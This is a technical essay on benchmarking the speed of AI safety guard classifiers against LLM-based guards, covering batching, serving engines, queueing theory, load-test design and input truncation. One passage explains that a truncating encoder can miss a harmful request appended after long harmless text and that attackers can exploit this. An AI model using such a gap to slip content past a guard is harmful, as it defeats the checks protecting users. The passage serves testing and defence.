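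GLiGuard is built on the same 12-layer encoder as the middle version of LEG. It takes 26 ms to process one text, which is even further above its floor than the LLM guards are above theirs. A batch of 16 texts takes 63 ms, only about twice as long, so the GPU must be idle for much of the time when it processes a single text.

Better software would therefore speed up both systems, and the ratio could move in either direction. If an engine brought Qwen3Guard-8B to twice its floor, about 190 ms, GLiGuard's speedup would fall from 16-fold to 7-fold. If the same effort also brought GLiGuard down to 10 ms, the speedup would be 19-fold. The published figure could turn out about right, but we can't tell from the published test, because both programs ran far slower than the hardware allows.

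### What a serving engine changes

Serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang can reduce the waiting time by recording the whole series of kernels once and replaying it with a single command. Compilers can also merge several kernels into one. In the Protect tests, WildGuard took about 11 ms per token in vLLM on an H100, including prefill. An H100 reads its memory about 1.7 times as fast as an A100, but that explains only part of the drop from 36 ms.

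Engines can also reuse work between requests through prefix caching, as in Uber's guard, which avoids processing the shared instructions again for every prompt. By the arithmetic above, an 8-billion-parameter model on an A100 needs at least 51 ms to prefill 1,000 tokens. If 930 of those tokens are cached, the minimum falls to about 8 ms, the time needed to read the weights once.

Encoders like GLiGuard cannot use prefix caching. Zaratiana and colleagues place the task and label names before the text and let every token influence every other, so the encoder must process the labels again for each new text. A benchmark that turns prefix caching off, or gives the LLM only a short instruction, removes an advantage the LLM would have in production. Zaratiana and colleagues do not state whether their token counts include GLiGuard's labels or the LLM guards' instructions.

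Lower precision shrinks the weights, so at 8 bits the minimum time per token for an 8-billion-parameter model falls from 8 ms to 4 ms. This helps only if reading the weights limits the speed. Qwen3Guard-4B at 16 bits has the same amount of weight data as the 8B model would have at 8 bits, and it was no faster than the 8B model in the GLiGuard test, so lower precision alone would probably not have helped there. Lower precision can also change verdicts, so a developer who uses it has to repeat the accuracy test.

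Batching has a large effect on systems that write a lot of text, because one reading of the weights can produce a token for every text in the batch. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) contains an unusually clear measurement of this. It introduces LR-Guard, a guard that reasons in internal states, as RealGuard does, and learns from a slower guard called ARBITER. ARBITER writes out a case for the text being safe, a case for it being unsafe, and a deliberation before its verdict. The speedups of LR-Guard over ARBITER, on one H100, were as follows:

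| What LR-Guard produces | One text at a time | Batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The winning hypothesis only | 133.1 | 22.6 |
| The winning hypothesis and the final structured answer | 19.4 | 10.9 |
| The above with the reasoning written out | 3.5 | 4.6 |

On the same GPU, LR-Guard's speedup over ARBITER ranges from 3.5 to 133 times, depending on batch size and what LR-Guard outputs. When LR-Guard gives only the winner, batching speeds up ARBITER far more than LR-Guard, so the speedup falls to a sixth of its unbatched value. When LR-Guard also writes out its reasoning, batching helps it slightly more than ARBITER, so the speedup rises.

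Batching may partly explain why published estimates of the time reasoning adds differ so much. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) compares ARBITER with a guard that does not reason, using 500 prompts and one H100. ARBITER takes 664 ms per prompt and the other guard takes 67 ms, a tenfold difference. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), unrestricted reasoning adds 170.7% to an average of 19 ms, a 2.7-fold difference, and reasoning limited to one sentence adds 34.9%. Those guards ran on eight A100s in vLLM, which batched requests as they arrived. The reasoning texts in the two studies probably also differ in length.

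Some serving options can slow a guard down, so tuning it includes choosing which ones to leave off. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Agrawal and colleagues tested it with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on four H100s. The median time per output token was 1.3 times lower, but the 99th percentile was 1.16 times higher, and the first token always arrived later because the small model also had to read the prompt. A guard whose first token is the verdict would therefore become slower.

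### Separating the method from the engineering

Developers of LLM serving systems have faced this problem for longer than developers of safety pipelines. Agrawal and colleagues reviewed developers' evaluations of twelve serving systems. Their first two complaints are that comparisons often mix up the effect of a new method with the quality of the code around it, and that researchers tune their own system but leave the baseline at default or arbitrary settings.

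Agrawal and colleagues' best example is NanoFlow, a system that splits batches into smaller pieces so that different parts of the GPU can work at the same time. Its developers reported 1.91 times the throughput of existing engines, but when they tested the components separately, they found that the splitting contributed only 16%. If that means a 1.16-fold gain, the rest of the engineering contributed a 1.65-fold gain (1.16 × 1.65 = 1.91). Agrawal and colleagues rightly praise the NanoFlow team for publishing this breakdown, because without it a reader would have credited the whole gain to the splitting.

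GLiGuard's speedup can be split in the same way, but only by using the estimated latency floor. Qwen3Guard-8B takes 426 ms, which is 4.4 times its floor, and that floor is 3.7 times GLiGuard's 26 ms. Multiplied together, these two ratios give the 16.4-fold speedup. No engine reaches the floor, so better serving software would speed up Qwen3Guard-8B by less than 4.4 times. A direct test would run Qwen3Guard-8B in vLLM or SGLang and report its latency next to the figure from "generate".

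Agrawal and colleagues judged that ten of the twelve systems had comparable implementations or tests that isolated the new method, and that nine had adequately tuned baselines. Many of the developers had built the baseline and the new system in the same code, which is easier when both are ways of scheduling the same LLM than when one is an encoder. Agrawal and colleagues worked mainly from published material, and some settings were still hard to find. For example, the original vLLM experiments used a fixed batch size of 8, which the paper does not mention and the reviewers found only by reading the code.

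Most of the failures they describe are omissions. The DistServe and LoongServe papers compared their systems with DeepSpeed-MII, an engine that reads long prompts in chunks, but did not report tuning the chunk size to the workload, although earlier work had shown that chunk size matters a great deal. For an LLM guard, the equivalent settings are the maximum output length, the batch limit, prefix caching and the precision of the weights. The developer of a new classifier should spend about as much effort tuning these settings as optimizing the classifier's own runtime, and should report what they tried.

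The age of the baseline model also matters. The DuoAttention method reduced memory use 2.55-fold on an older type of model and 1.67-fold on a newer type that already used less memory. Agrawal and colleagues cite this result to argue for testing on current models. Similarly, an encoder's speedup over a 2024 guard model may not carry over to one that processes and generates text more efficiently.

### The same device or the same budget

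Running both systems on one device shows which is faster on that device. It doesn't always show which would be faster or cheaper in deployment, because operators may run the two on different hardware. GLiGuard's weights fill less than 1% of an A100's memory, so its operator might well choose a cheaper GPU or a CPU, whereas Qwen3Guard-8B at 16-bit precision needs a GPU with more than 16 GB of memory.

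A same-budget test lets each system use the hardware that suits it, up to a fixed total cost. This avoids the mistake of the GuardNet comparison, in which the LLMs ran on a CPU. It also avoids giving the encoder an expensive GPU that it barely uses. However, the result depends on prices and no longer isolates the effect of the model.

Differences in hardware can make a larger model run faster than a smaller one. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) describes a two-stage cascade for Chinese-language prompts about law and compliance. The first stage counts words, compares the prompt with stored examples and applies a set of decision trees. It has fewer than 5 million parameters in total and takes 38.91 ms on a CPU. The second stage is a 322-million-parameter encoder that takes 21.77 ms on a Huawei Ascend 910C, a processor built for neural networks. Calling the first stage "lightweight" because it has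 fewer parameters would wrongly suggest that it is faster.

Chen also compares COGNIT-Guard with LLM guards, but only by listing latencies such as "~200–600 ms" for Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and ShieldGemma. None of these guards ran on the Ascend processor. WildGuard's time was far below that range in the Protect test and above it in the GLiNER Guard test.

### Where the timer starts and stops

COGNIT-Guard is most useful as a record of how many different latencies one system can have. Chen reports three for the first stage alone:

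- 10.50 ms for the decision trees, when the numbers that describe the prompt are already in a cache;
- 38.91 ms for a new prompt, including splitting it into words and comparing it with stored examples;
- 85.36 ms when the system also retrieves similar examples as evidence for a human reviewer.

Only the second figure applies to a live check, because the first leaves out work that every new prompt requires. The two differ almost fourfold. A developer makes the same mistake by timing a classifier on prepared inputs but timing the LLM baseline from raw text.

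The difference also affects the cascade's results. In the offline test, which uses cached inputs, the cascade averages 14.27 ms, compared with 21.76 ms for sending every prompt to the encoder, so it appears 1.5 times as fast. In the live test, the cascade averages 41.63 ms, and communication between the two processors adds 28.80 ms for each prompt that goes on to the encoder. If sending a prompt straight to the encoder also added 28.80 ms, that prompt would take about 51 ms, and the cascade would be only 1.2 times as fast.

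Even this result depends on the first stage forwarding few prompts. In the live test, it forwarded 7 of 130 prompts, or 5.4%. At the stricter setting behind the 14.27 ms figure, it forwarded 33.7%. At that rate, the live cascade would average about 56 ms and be slower than the encoder alone. Readers can calculate this because Chen publishes all the components.

The first requests after a system starts are often slow because the software is still reserving memory and preparing kernels. Chen measured 48.20 ms for the encoder from a cold start, 32.40 ms with memory reserved in advance, and 21.77 ms after 20 warm-up runs with the weights kept on the processor. If a test warmed up only one of two identical systems, the other would appear to take 2.2 times as long.

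A lack of warm-up runs may have inflated a figure in one of Chen's own tables, which lists 44.85 ms for the encoder before it was trained on compliance questions and 21.37 ms afterwards. Training changes the values of the weights but not the amount of computation, so it should not have halved the time, and another table gives 22.88 ms for the untrained version. Zaratiana and colleagues used warm-up runs for every configuration. For a service that starts a new machine whenever traffic rises, the time without warm-up is also worth reporting for both systems.

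A timer can understate how long a GPU takes, because the CPU usually puts work for the GPU in a queue and carries on without waiting for it to finish. If the timer stops at that point, it records only the time taken to queue the work. To get the real time, the program has to wait for the GPU to finish before stopping the timer. This wait is called synchronisation, and Chen does it explicitly before and after each run.

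A benchmark that stops its timer without waiting for the GPU to finish (synchronising) tends to make an encoder look faster than it is. When an LLM generates text, the CPU normally has to check each token before continuing, so it waits for the GPU anyway. An encoder needs only a single pass, and that call can return before the GPU has finished. Zaratiana and colleagues do not mention synchronisation, but a serious error is unlikely because GLiGuard's latency rises from 26 to 73 ms with longer inputs. If they had timed only the queueing of the work, it would hardly change.

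### A local system against a hosted model

The largest ratios often come from comparing a program on the developer's own machine with a model on someone else's. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a program that checks an AI agent's actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending data over the internet, before the agent carries them out. The program uses 170 rules and a step that undoes common ways of disguising a command. Its median check took 1.72 ms on an Apple M4 processor. The baseline was DeepSeek-V3, a large general LLM that Yang accessed through the provider's service, and its median was 1,345 ms. The claimed latency difference of roughly 780-fold is the ratio of these two medians.

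The 1,345 ms include the journey over the network, which Yang puts at about 200 to 600 ms and calls a fundamental cost of moderation with LLMs. It is a cost of using a remote service. An LLM on the same machine would not pay it, and a remote copy of the rules would. The ratio changes a great deal with the location of the two systems:

| Comparison | Speedup of the rules |
|---|---|
| Rules local, DeepSeek-V3 remote (as published) | 780 |
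| Network time removed from DeepSeek-V3 | 430 to 670 |
| Both systems remote | 2 to 7 |

The last row, which assumes that a remote copy of the rules would need the same network time, is the right comparison for a company that plans to sell the check as an online service. The first row is right for a developer who would otherwise call DeepSeek's service from the same laptop, and the claim is then accurate if it names that alternative. Nobody can repeat the measurement exactly, because the provider's hardware and its load during the test are unknown.

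None of the rows shows whether rules are much faster than a guard model built for speed. Uber's one-token guard takes a median of 19 to 25 ms, 11 to 15 times as long as Yang's rules, though Uber uses it for a different task. Yang had planned to include Llama Guard 3 but could not reach the company that hosts it. The model's weights are public, so running a local copy would have solved this problem and allowed a comparison without a network.

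Software can affect latency even when the hosted model stays the same. Yang also sent the actions to DeepSeek-V3 through NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to LLM applications, and the median latency rose from 1,345 to 3,558 ms.

A median can hide the remote calls altogether, as it does for a combined version of AgentTrust in which rules block the actions they recognise as dangerous and DeepSeek-V3 reviews everything else. On Yang's set of 630 realistic actions, the median is 8.6 ms, even though each call to DeepSeek-V3 takes about 1.6 seconds on average. In that set, 55% of the actions are dangerous and the rules block just over half of all actions on their own, so the median falls just within the group that skips the LLM. An agent that mostly does harmless work would wait for the LLM on nearly every action.

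### Times copied from other papers

Some developers copy times from earlier papers instead of running every baseline. Islam and Surdeanu timed LEG and a few small models themselves, one prompt at a time, but used published times for GuardReasoner, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and DuoGuard. They consider the comparison fair because the other researchers had also used an H100.

The resulting table lists GuardReasoner, which writes about 260 tokens, at 27 to 36 ms, and the smallest Llama Guard 3, which writes a short label, at 59 ms. The smallest GuardReasoner and this Llama Guard 3 are both based on Meta's one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, but the GuardReasoner model seems to need half the time while writing far more text.

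*GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports 35.77 ms and 260.26 output tokens per query for its 8-billion-parameter version, run in vLLM on one H100. That time is below the decode floor, so it cannot be how long one user waits. An H100 reads about 3,350 GB per second, so reading the model's weights takes at least 4.8 ms per token, or at least 1.2 seconds for 260 tokens. The reported time is 35 times lower and corresponds to 7,300 tokens per second, while a single request could produce at most about 210.

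Liu and colleagues most likely had vLLM process many queries together and divided the total time by the number of queries. They do not say how they calculated the figure, but no single request could run that fast in ordinary decoding. The same is true of their comparison model, which writes only labels. Its figure is 13.87 ms for 17 tokens, but a single request would take at least 82 ms. The ratio of 2.6 between the two models is therefore a ratio of throughput, and may be valid as one.

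Comparing the 35.77 ms with times for single requests is misleading. From such a comparison, Islam and Surdeanu conclude that their smallest model, at 7.81 ms, is over three times as fast as GuardReasoner. For single requests, their model must be at least 24 times as fast as the smallest GuardReasoner and 160 times as fast as the largest. The copied figures made LEG look slower by comparison than it is, which suggests an honest mistake.

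The LEG paper also copies a memory figure, and this one favours LEG. It reports that GuardReasoner needs up to 78 GB of GPU memory, about 75 times as much as the smallest LEG model. Liu and colleagues explain that they set vLLM to use 95% of the GPU's memory, which is why the one-billion-parameter version occupies 77.66 GB and the eight-billion-parameter version 78.25 GB. The smaller version's weights take up about 2.5 GB, and vLLM reserves the rest as working space for handling many requests at once.

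Other researchers have published much longer times for the same model. GuardReasoner-8B took 792 ms per text in the RealGuard test and 4,408 ms in the CoLaGuard test, the latter 123 times its developers' figure. The CoLaGuard time is about 16 ms per token, roughly three times the floor for an H100, which is plausible for single requests in simple software. Readers can check other published times by multiplying the per-token floor by the number of output tokens. If the reported time is shorter than the result, it is probably an average over a batch, unless the test used several GPUs or a shortcut such as speculative decoding.

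Comparing speedups instead of times solves only part of the problem. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* states that times from different papers are not comparable, and instead compares each guard's speedup over the reasoning guard it was built to replace. CoLaGuard and two similar guards have speedups of 8.9 to 12.9, and LR-Guard has a speedup of 133 for single texts. But LR-Guard is measured against a different baseline, ARBITER, which generates arguments for both sides of every case before it decides. The 133 also counts only the time until LR-Guard chooses a side. The speedup is 19.4 when LR-Guard also writes its final answer, as CoLaGuard must write its labels. Finding out how much of the remaining difference comes from ARBITER's longer reasoning would require timing LR-Guard and CoLaGuard on the same machine.

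## Which requests and how much traffic should the test use?

Minko and colleagues report that the 147-million-parameter version of GLiNER Guard takes about 20 ms to screen a single request on an A100, but has a median latency of 480 ms under heavy traffic on the same type of GPU. The latency is higher under heavy traffic because the GPU was probably handling more than 90 requests at once. Any reported speedup therefore needs a description of the workload, meaning the texts in the test and the way they arrive.

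The description of the test traffic should give the length and language of the texts, the number of turns in a conversation, the share of harmful requests, the policy text or labels that go with each request, and the arrival pattern. The share of harmful requests affects speed mainly in pipelines that do different amounts of work on harmful and harmless texts, such as cascades. The other properties can change the result for almost any system.

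### Benchmark prompts and production prompts

Headline speedups often come from short texts. GLiGuard's 16-fold latency advantage, for example, applies to inputs of 64 tokens and shrinks as inputs get longer. Production prompts are often much longer. Agrawal and colleagues summarise three public records of production traffic, two from Microsoft's Azure cloud and one, called Mooncake, from the chatbot Kimi. The lengths are in tokens.

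| Traffic | Median prompt | P99 prompt | Median answer | P99 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, conversation | 928 | 6,683 | 41 | 694 |
| Azure, code | 1,928 | 7,685 | 8 | 276 |
| Mooncake | 6,345 | 61,616 | 30 | 898 |

Developers of serving engines have also relied on short prompts. Tests of the Orca engine used prompts of 32 to 512 tokens, and the original vLLM tests used two datasets whose prompts averaged 161 and 19 tokens. Agrawal and colleagues judged that only three of the twelve systems they reviewed had a varied enough workload.

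The production records cover everything the main model receives, which can include instructions, earlier turns and whole documents. A safety check may read only part of that, so the records may not be the right workload for testing it. Uber's guard gets mostly short inputs. Pal and colleagues found that 85.7% of 23,738 production prompts had fewer than 1,000 tokens. Since shared instructions and policy text make up about 93% of the input, the message itself is probably only a few dozen tokens in most cases. A check on answers also gets shorter texts than a check on prompts, unless it reads the prompt as well.

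The developer should therefore decide which text the check has to read, then take the text lengths from the product's logs. A length of 64 tokens may be about right for a ride-booking assistant, but it is far too short for a coding assistant.

Two tests that use the same public dataset can still have inputs of different lengths. In *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks*, Chandrasekar and Kramberger (2026) ran two benchmarking tools on the same set of conversations and found a 50% difference in the number of input tokens, because the tools shorten and sample the texts differently. Models also divide text into tokens differently, especially in languages other than English, so "64 tokens" can mean different amounts of text for two systems. A fair test gives both systems identical texts and reports the length in each system's own tokens.

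### Texts longer than the encoder's limit

Encoders usually have a maximum input length, and software may cut off the excess without warning. Minko and colleagues trained every version of GLiNER Guard on sequences of at most 384 tokens, and they describe the short context window as a weakness on very long inputs. Their model card gives no limit for production use. Superlinked's third-party catalogue page, *fastino/gliguard-LLMGuardrails-300M*, lists a maximum of 512 tokens for Fastino's GLiGuard. Zaratiana and colleagues timed GLiGuard on inputs of up to 1,024 tokens, so either the model can run past the listed limit or the test truncated the longest inputs.

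A 384-token limit would exclude most of a typical production prompt. The table shows how much of the median prompt an encoder would read in one pass, and how many pieces the prompt would have to be split into for the encoder to read all of it. It assumes that the pieces don't overlap and that the labels use no tokens.

| Traffic | Share of median prompt read | Pieces for median prompt | Pieces for P99 prompt |
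|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, conversation | 41% | 3 | 18 |
| Azure, code | 20% | 6 | 21 |
| Mooncake | 6% | 17 | 161 |

An encoder that reads only the beginning of a text can miss a harmful request that follows a long harmless passage, and attackers can exploit this. Truncation also inflates the encoder's speedup on long texts. The encoder skips everything past its limit, so its latency stops rising there, while an LLM that reads the whole text takes longer as the text grows. A latency that levels off at a certain length is therefore a sign of truncation. The developer can confirm it by adding a harmful sentence to the end of a long harmless text and checking whether the scores stay the same.

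Splitting the text solves this problem, but the test then has to time every piece. The median Azure code prompt needs six pieces, which take 120 ms if the encoder processes them one after another at 20 ms each. An 8-billion-parameter LLM needs at least 99 ms to prefill the same prompt on an A100, so the encoder could lose most or all of its speed advantage over a guard that answers in one token.

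Running the six pieces as a batch would be much quicker. GLiGuard, for instance, took only 2.4 times as long for 16 texts as for one. But each piece still uses capacity. If each uses as much as a request in GLiNER Guard's load test, the 193.6 requests per second that the encoder handled there would correspond to about 32 prompts of this length per second.

Splitting prompts also affects accuracy. If the encoder wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 5.9% of harmless six-piece prompts. It may also miss a harmful request that falls across two pieces. Letting the pieces overlap reduces that risk but can add more pieces. The accuracy test should therefore use the same splitting as the speed test.

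Some operators, like Uber, refuse long texts. The refused prompts make up 2.1% of Uber's traffic and would be among the slowest to process, so they would probably determine the P99 if the guard processed them.

### Labels, policies and earlier turns

The labels or policy text can be longer than the message. The basic example on GLiNER Guard's model card uses six labels, a longer example uses 38, and the complete list has 102. If the 384-token limit includes the labels, 102 labels at about three tokens each would leave fewer than 100 tokens for the message.

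The 147-million-parameter version of GLiNER Guard processes its labels again with every text. A related model processes labels and texts separately, so an operator with a fixed policy can store the processed labels and reuse them, much as an LLM guard does with prefix caching. A test with two labels and a one-line policy is a poor guide to the speed and cost of a product that needs a hundred labels or a page of rules, and it could favour either system.

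A safety check has more text to read in a conversation than in a single prompt. Upadhyaya and Mishra (2026) point out in *LLMRunner* that most benchmarks of LLM servers send unrelated single prompts, although a study of one million ChatGPT conversations found that most had several turns. If a conversation has eight turns of 200 tokens each and the check rereads the whole history every turn, it reads 7,200 tokens in total instead of 1,600. An LLM guard with prefix caching processes only the 1,600 new tokens, as long as the earlier results are still in memory. An encoder like GLiGuard has to process all 7,200, and if its limit is 384 tokens, it must split the history into two pieces at the second turn and five at the eighth.

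Whether the earlier results are still in memory depends on how long users pause between messages and how many other conversations are active. Upadhyaya and Mishra's testing tool therefore simulates the pauses. Chandrasekar and Kramberger recommend reporting the share of input that came from the cache, because the order of the requests alone can change it. The length of the test also matters. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) warns that the first minutes of a run look too good, because the cache works better before the server's memory fills up.

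### How the test sends its requests

The simplest speed test sends one request, waits for the verdict and then sends the next. This measures latency on an otherwise idle machine, and most published speedups for guard models come from such tests. The method is reasonable for studying a model, but it cannot show what happens when several users send requests at the same time.

A fixed-concurrency test runs several of these loops in parallel. With 100 simulated clients, the system never has more than 100 unfinished requests, however slow it becomes. Researchers call this a closed test. In an open test, requests arrive whether or not the system has finished the earlier ones.

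Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter (2006), in *Open Versus Closed*, compared open and closed tests on web servers, a database and a simulated auction site. When the machine was equally busy in both, the average response time could be ten or more times as long in the open test. They also surveyed tools for generating web traffic and found that most were closed, and that it was often hard to tell which kind a tool was.

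Closed tests hide waiting time because the clients stop sending requests when the system stalls, so the requests that other users would have made in the meantime never appear in the results. The programmer Gil Tene named this problem "coordinated omission" and explains it in a post with that title (Tene, 2013).

In a test described in the documentation for *wrk2*, a tool for load-testing web servers, Tene froze the server for 1.4 seconds while the tool was sending 2,000 requests per second over 100 connections. The P99 latency was 6.04 ms when measured from the moment the tool actually sent each request, but 1.27 seconds, about 200 times as long, when measured from the moment it should have sent each request.

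This is because each connection can wait for only one request at a time, so at most 100 requests were in progress during the freeze. That is 0.25% of the 39,500 requests the tool recorded, too few to affect the P99. But users sending 2,000 requests per second would have sent about 2,800 during the freeze, or 7% of the total.

Some tools estimate the missing latencies afterwards and add them to the results. In a reply to Tene's post, the programmer Martin Thompson objects that this still makes the system look too good, because the missing requests would have put extra load on it.

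Researchers disagree about which kind of test suits LLMs. *Think Before You Grid-Search* requires open tests, because an overloaded system in a closed test automatically receives less work. Upadhyaya and Mishra prefer closed tests with pauses, because people who chat with a model wait for its reply before writing again.

Schroeder and colleagues describe a "partly-open" system, in which new users keep arriving regardless of the system's speed, and each one sends a few requests one after another and then leaves. This model fits a public chatbot well, and an open test approximates it when visits are short. A closed test is right when the number of clients is fixed, for example when ten agents each wait for a verdict before their next action, or when a company screens a stored archive.

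### How a twofold speedup becomes sixfold

Even when a system is fast enough on average, requests sometimes arrive close together and have to wait. The simplest model of this is the M/M/1 queue, in which one machine handles one request at a time, requests arrive at random, and the time each one needs also varies randomly (following an exponential distribution). The average time from arrival to completion is then

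average latency = 1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)

The service rate is the number of requests the machine could complete per second if it never sat idle. Suppose a new classifier needs 20 ms per request on average and the baseline needs 40 ms, so their service rates are 50 and 25 requests per second. When 20 requests arrive per second, the classifier's average latency is 1/(50 − 20) seconds, or 33 ms, and the baseline's is 1/(25 − 20) seconds, or 200 ms.

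| Requests per second | Classifier (ms) | Baseline (ms) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle machine | 20 | 40 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 25 | 67 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 33 | 200 | 6.0 |
| 24 | 38 | 1,000 | 26 |
| 30 | 50 | grows without limit | – |

Only the traffic changes between the rows. At 20 requests per second, the baseline is busy 80% of the time and the classifier only 40%, so requests to the baseline wait much longer. A developer could truthfully advertise any speedup from 2 upwards by choosing the traffic. The twofold speedup measured at idle would understate the classifier's advantage for an operator who has one machine and receives 20 requests per second. The 26-fold speedup would mislead almost everyone, because no sensible operator runs a machine at 96% of capacity when a second one would remove most of the wait.

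Variation in the requests matters too. Chandrasekar and Kramberger give the general formula for the average wait:

average wait = arrival rate × average of (service time)² ÷ (2 × share of time idle)

If every request took exactly 20 ms on one system and 40 ms on the other, the waits would be half as long, and the average latencies at 20 requests per second would be 27 and 120 ms, a 4.5-fold speedup. The formula squares the service time, so a few very long texts can delay all requests. A test that uses only texts of average length misses this delay.

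### Why batching changes the picture

LLM servers don't follow the M/M/1 formula closely, because they process requests in batches. A request that arrives while others are in progress can often join them instead of waiting for them to finish. Uber's guard, for example, has a median latency of 19 ms at 5 requests per second. If it handled requests one at a time with an average service time of 19 ms, the formula would predict a median of about 260 ms at 50 requests per second. The guard's actual median at that rate is only 25 ms.

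Even with batching, a backlog grows when requests arrive faster than the system can complete them. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) describes a test in which 1.68 requests arrived per second. SGLang completed 1.66 per second and kept up. vLLM completed 1.58 per second, and its backlog grew as long as requests kept arriving.

The same paper derives a formula for how long a request waits if it arrives halfway through such a test. If requests arrive for a time *T* and the system completes a share *d* fewer than arrive, the wait is about *d*/(1 − *d*) × *T*/2. With vLLM's shortfall of 4.4%, that is 14 seconds in a ten-minute test and 28 seconds in a twenty-minute one. The actual backlog can be smaller if some requests have to wait for earlier ones to finish. Once the baseline falls behind, a latency speedup depends mostly on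 how long the test lasted, so the developer should report that the baseline could not keep up instead of quoting a ratio.

### GLiNER Guard's load test

Minko and colleagues are among the few developers of safety classifiers to report a test under load. They used one A100 to run the 147-million-parameter encoder and GLiNER2, the general-purpose model whose design the encoder follows. The server combined up to 64 requests into a batch. They tried each model with three runtimes: PyTorch, the ONNX format with NVIDIA's standard CUDA software, and the ONNX format with NVIDIA's TensorRT optimiser.

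| Model | Runtime | Requests per second | P50 (ms) | P95 (ms) | P99 (ms) | Errors | Requests in flight (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiNER Guard | PyTorch | 148.2 | 570 | 1,500 | 1,700 | 0% | 84 |
| GLiNER Guard | ONNX CUDA | 170.6 | 540 | 870 | 1,000 | 0% | 92 |
| GLiNER Guard | ONNX TensorRT | 193.6 | 480 | 750 | 900 | 0% | 93 |
| GLiNER2 | PyTorch | 83.7 | 1,200 | 2,000 | 2,400 | 12.95% | 100 |
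| GLiNER2 | ONNX CUDA | 90.8 | 1,000 | 1,700 | 2,100 | 0% | 91 |
| GLiNER2 | ONNX TensorRT | 122.6 | 740 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 0% | 91 |

The last column is an estimate from Little's law, which holds for any stable system:

average number of requests in the system = requests per second × average latency in seconds

For GLiNER Guard with TensorRT, 193.6 × 0.48 is about 93. The estimate is rough because Minko and colleagues report the median latency, and the average is probably somewhat higher.

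The estimates are similar in all six rows, although throughput more than doubles from the slowest row to the fastest. In an open test, a faster system would normally have fewer requests in progress. The similar estimates therefore suggest a closed test with about 100 clients, but Minko and colleagues do not state the number of clients, the arrival pattern or the length of the texts.

If it was a closed test, the 480 ms depends on the number of clients as much as on the model. With 50 clients and a GPU that was still fully busy, the median would be about half as long. The P99 below one second that the abstract presents as a result would also change with the number of clients. Throughput and latency would then be two measurements of the same advantage. With TensorRT, GLiNER Guard has 1.58 times the throughput of GLiNER2 and a median latency 1.54 times lower, as Little's law predicts when the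 number of requests in flight is constant.

Testing under load can reveal a difference that single-request timings miss. With one request at a time, GLiNER Guard takes 20 ms and GLiNER2 takes 21 ms, a difference of 5%. Under load, their throughput differs by 58%. A single short text probably leaves most of the GPU idle, so the smaller model's advantage appears only when the GPU has enough work.

The choice of runtime matters about as much as the choice of model. Moving GLiNER Guard from PyTorch to TensorRT reduces median latency by only 16% but almost halves P99 latency, from 1,700 to 900 ms. GLiNER2 with TensorRT has a lower P99 than GLiNER Guard with PyTorch (1,400 against 1,700 ms), so optimising only GLiNER2, the older model, could reverse the ranking.

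GLiNER2 with PyTorch, the only setup in the table with errors, failed on 12.95% of requests, and a failed request returns no safety verdict. If failures count as exceeding every latency limit, this setup has no valid P95 or P99, and the 2,000 and 2,400 ms in the table make it look better than it was.

The test included no LLM guard, so the 2.7-fold speedup over YuFeng-XGuard applies only to single requests and could be larger or smaller under load. Latency on this server may also differ from 20 ms in light traffic. Minko and colleagues list a batching timeout of 50 ms, which is probably the longest the server waits for a batch to fill. If so, a request that arrives alone could take up to 70 ms.

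### Capacity within a latency limit

A better comparison measures both systems at many levels of traffic. Chandrasekar and Kramberger call the result a latency profile. The tester starts with a low request rate and raises it in steps until the number of requests completed per second stops rising, recording the latency at each step. For a safety check, both systems should receive the same texts on the same schedule, and the timer should start when each request is due. The report should give the P50, P90 and P99 latency and the share of failed requests at every step.

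The most useful number from the profile is capacity, Agrawal and colleagues' term for the highest request rate a system can sustain within a stated latency limit. An operator can use it to work out how many machines the expected traffic requires. Using capacity also avoids dividing by a latency that is growing without limit.

The limit has to come from the product, because it can change the ratio considerably. In an M/M/1 queue the P99 is about 4.6 times the average latency, so the capacities of the 20 ms classifier and the 40 ms baseline are easy to calculate:

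| Limit on P99 latency | Classifier (requests per second) | Baseline (requests per second) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ms | 45 | 20 | 2.2 |
| 500 ms | 41 | 16 | 2.6 |
| 200 ms | 27 | 2 | 14 |

A strict latency limit favours the faster system because the baseline can barely meet it even when idle. A developer could exploit this by choosing a limit just above the baseline's idle P99. A limit can also be so loose that no user would accept the delays it allows. Agrawal and colleagues criticise the tests of LoongServe, a system for very long prompts, because some reported figures imply waiting thousands of seconds for the first token.

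The program that sends the requests must also be fast enough. Chandrasekar and Kramberger tested several such programs on a simulated server that responds almost instantly. vLLM's own benchmarking tool sent only 146 requests per second when set to send 1,000. This and other single-process tools added between 8 ms and 58 seconds of latency, while the multi-process tool that Chandrasekar and Kramberger recommend added 0.63 ms. Each simulated answer had 200 tokens, so a test of guards with one-word verdicts would put less load on the tools. But it takes many more requests to load a fast encoder than a slow LLM, so a slow tool is likely to understate the encoder's advantage. Comparing the requested rate with the achieved rate usually reveals the problem.

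Uber's published figures come close to a capacity measurement. With a limit of 100 ms on the model call, Uber's guard can handle at least 50 requests per second on one accelerator if the limit applies to the P90, and about 30 if it applies to the P99. Minko and colleagues' load test of GLiNER Guard gives a rate of 194 requests per second with a P99 of 900 ms, but they report only one level of traffic for each runtime. We don't know how many requests per second GLiNER Guard could handle within 100 ms, so the two load tests can't show which guard would need fewer machines.

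## How is equal protection established before speeds are compared?

A speedup is useful only if the faster system protects the product about as well as the slower one. A developer can show this by comparing speeds at equal quality, or quality at equal speed. If neither is possible, the developer can plot quality against speed for several versions of each system and let readers pick the tradeoff that suits them.

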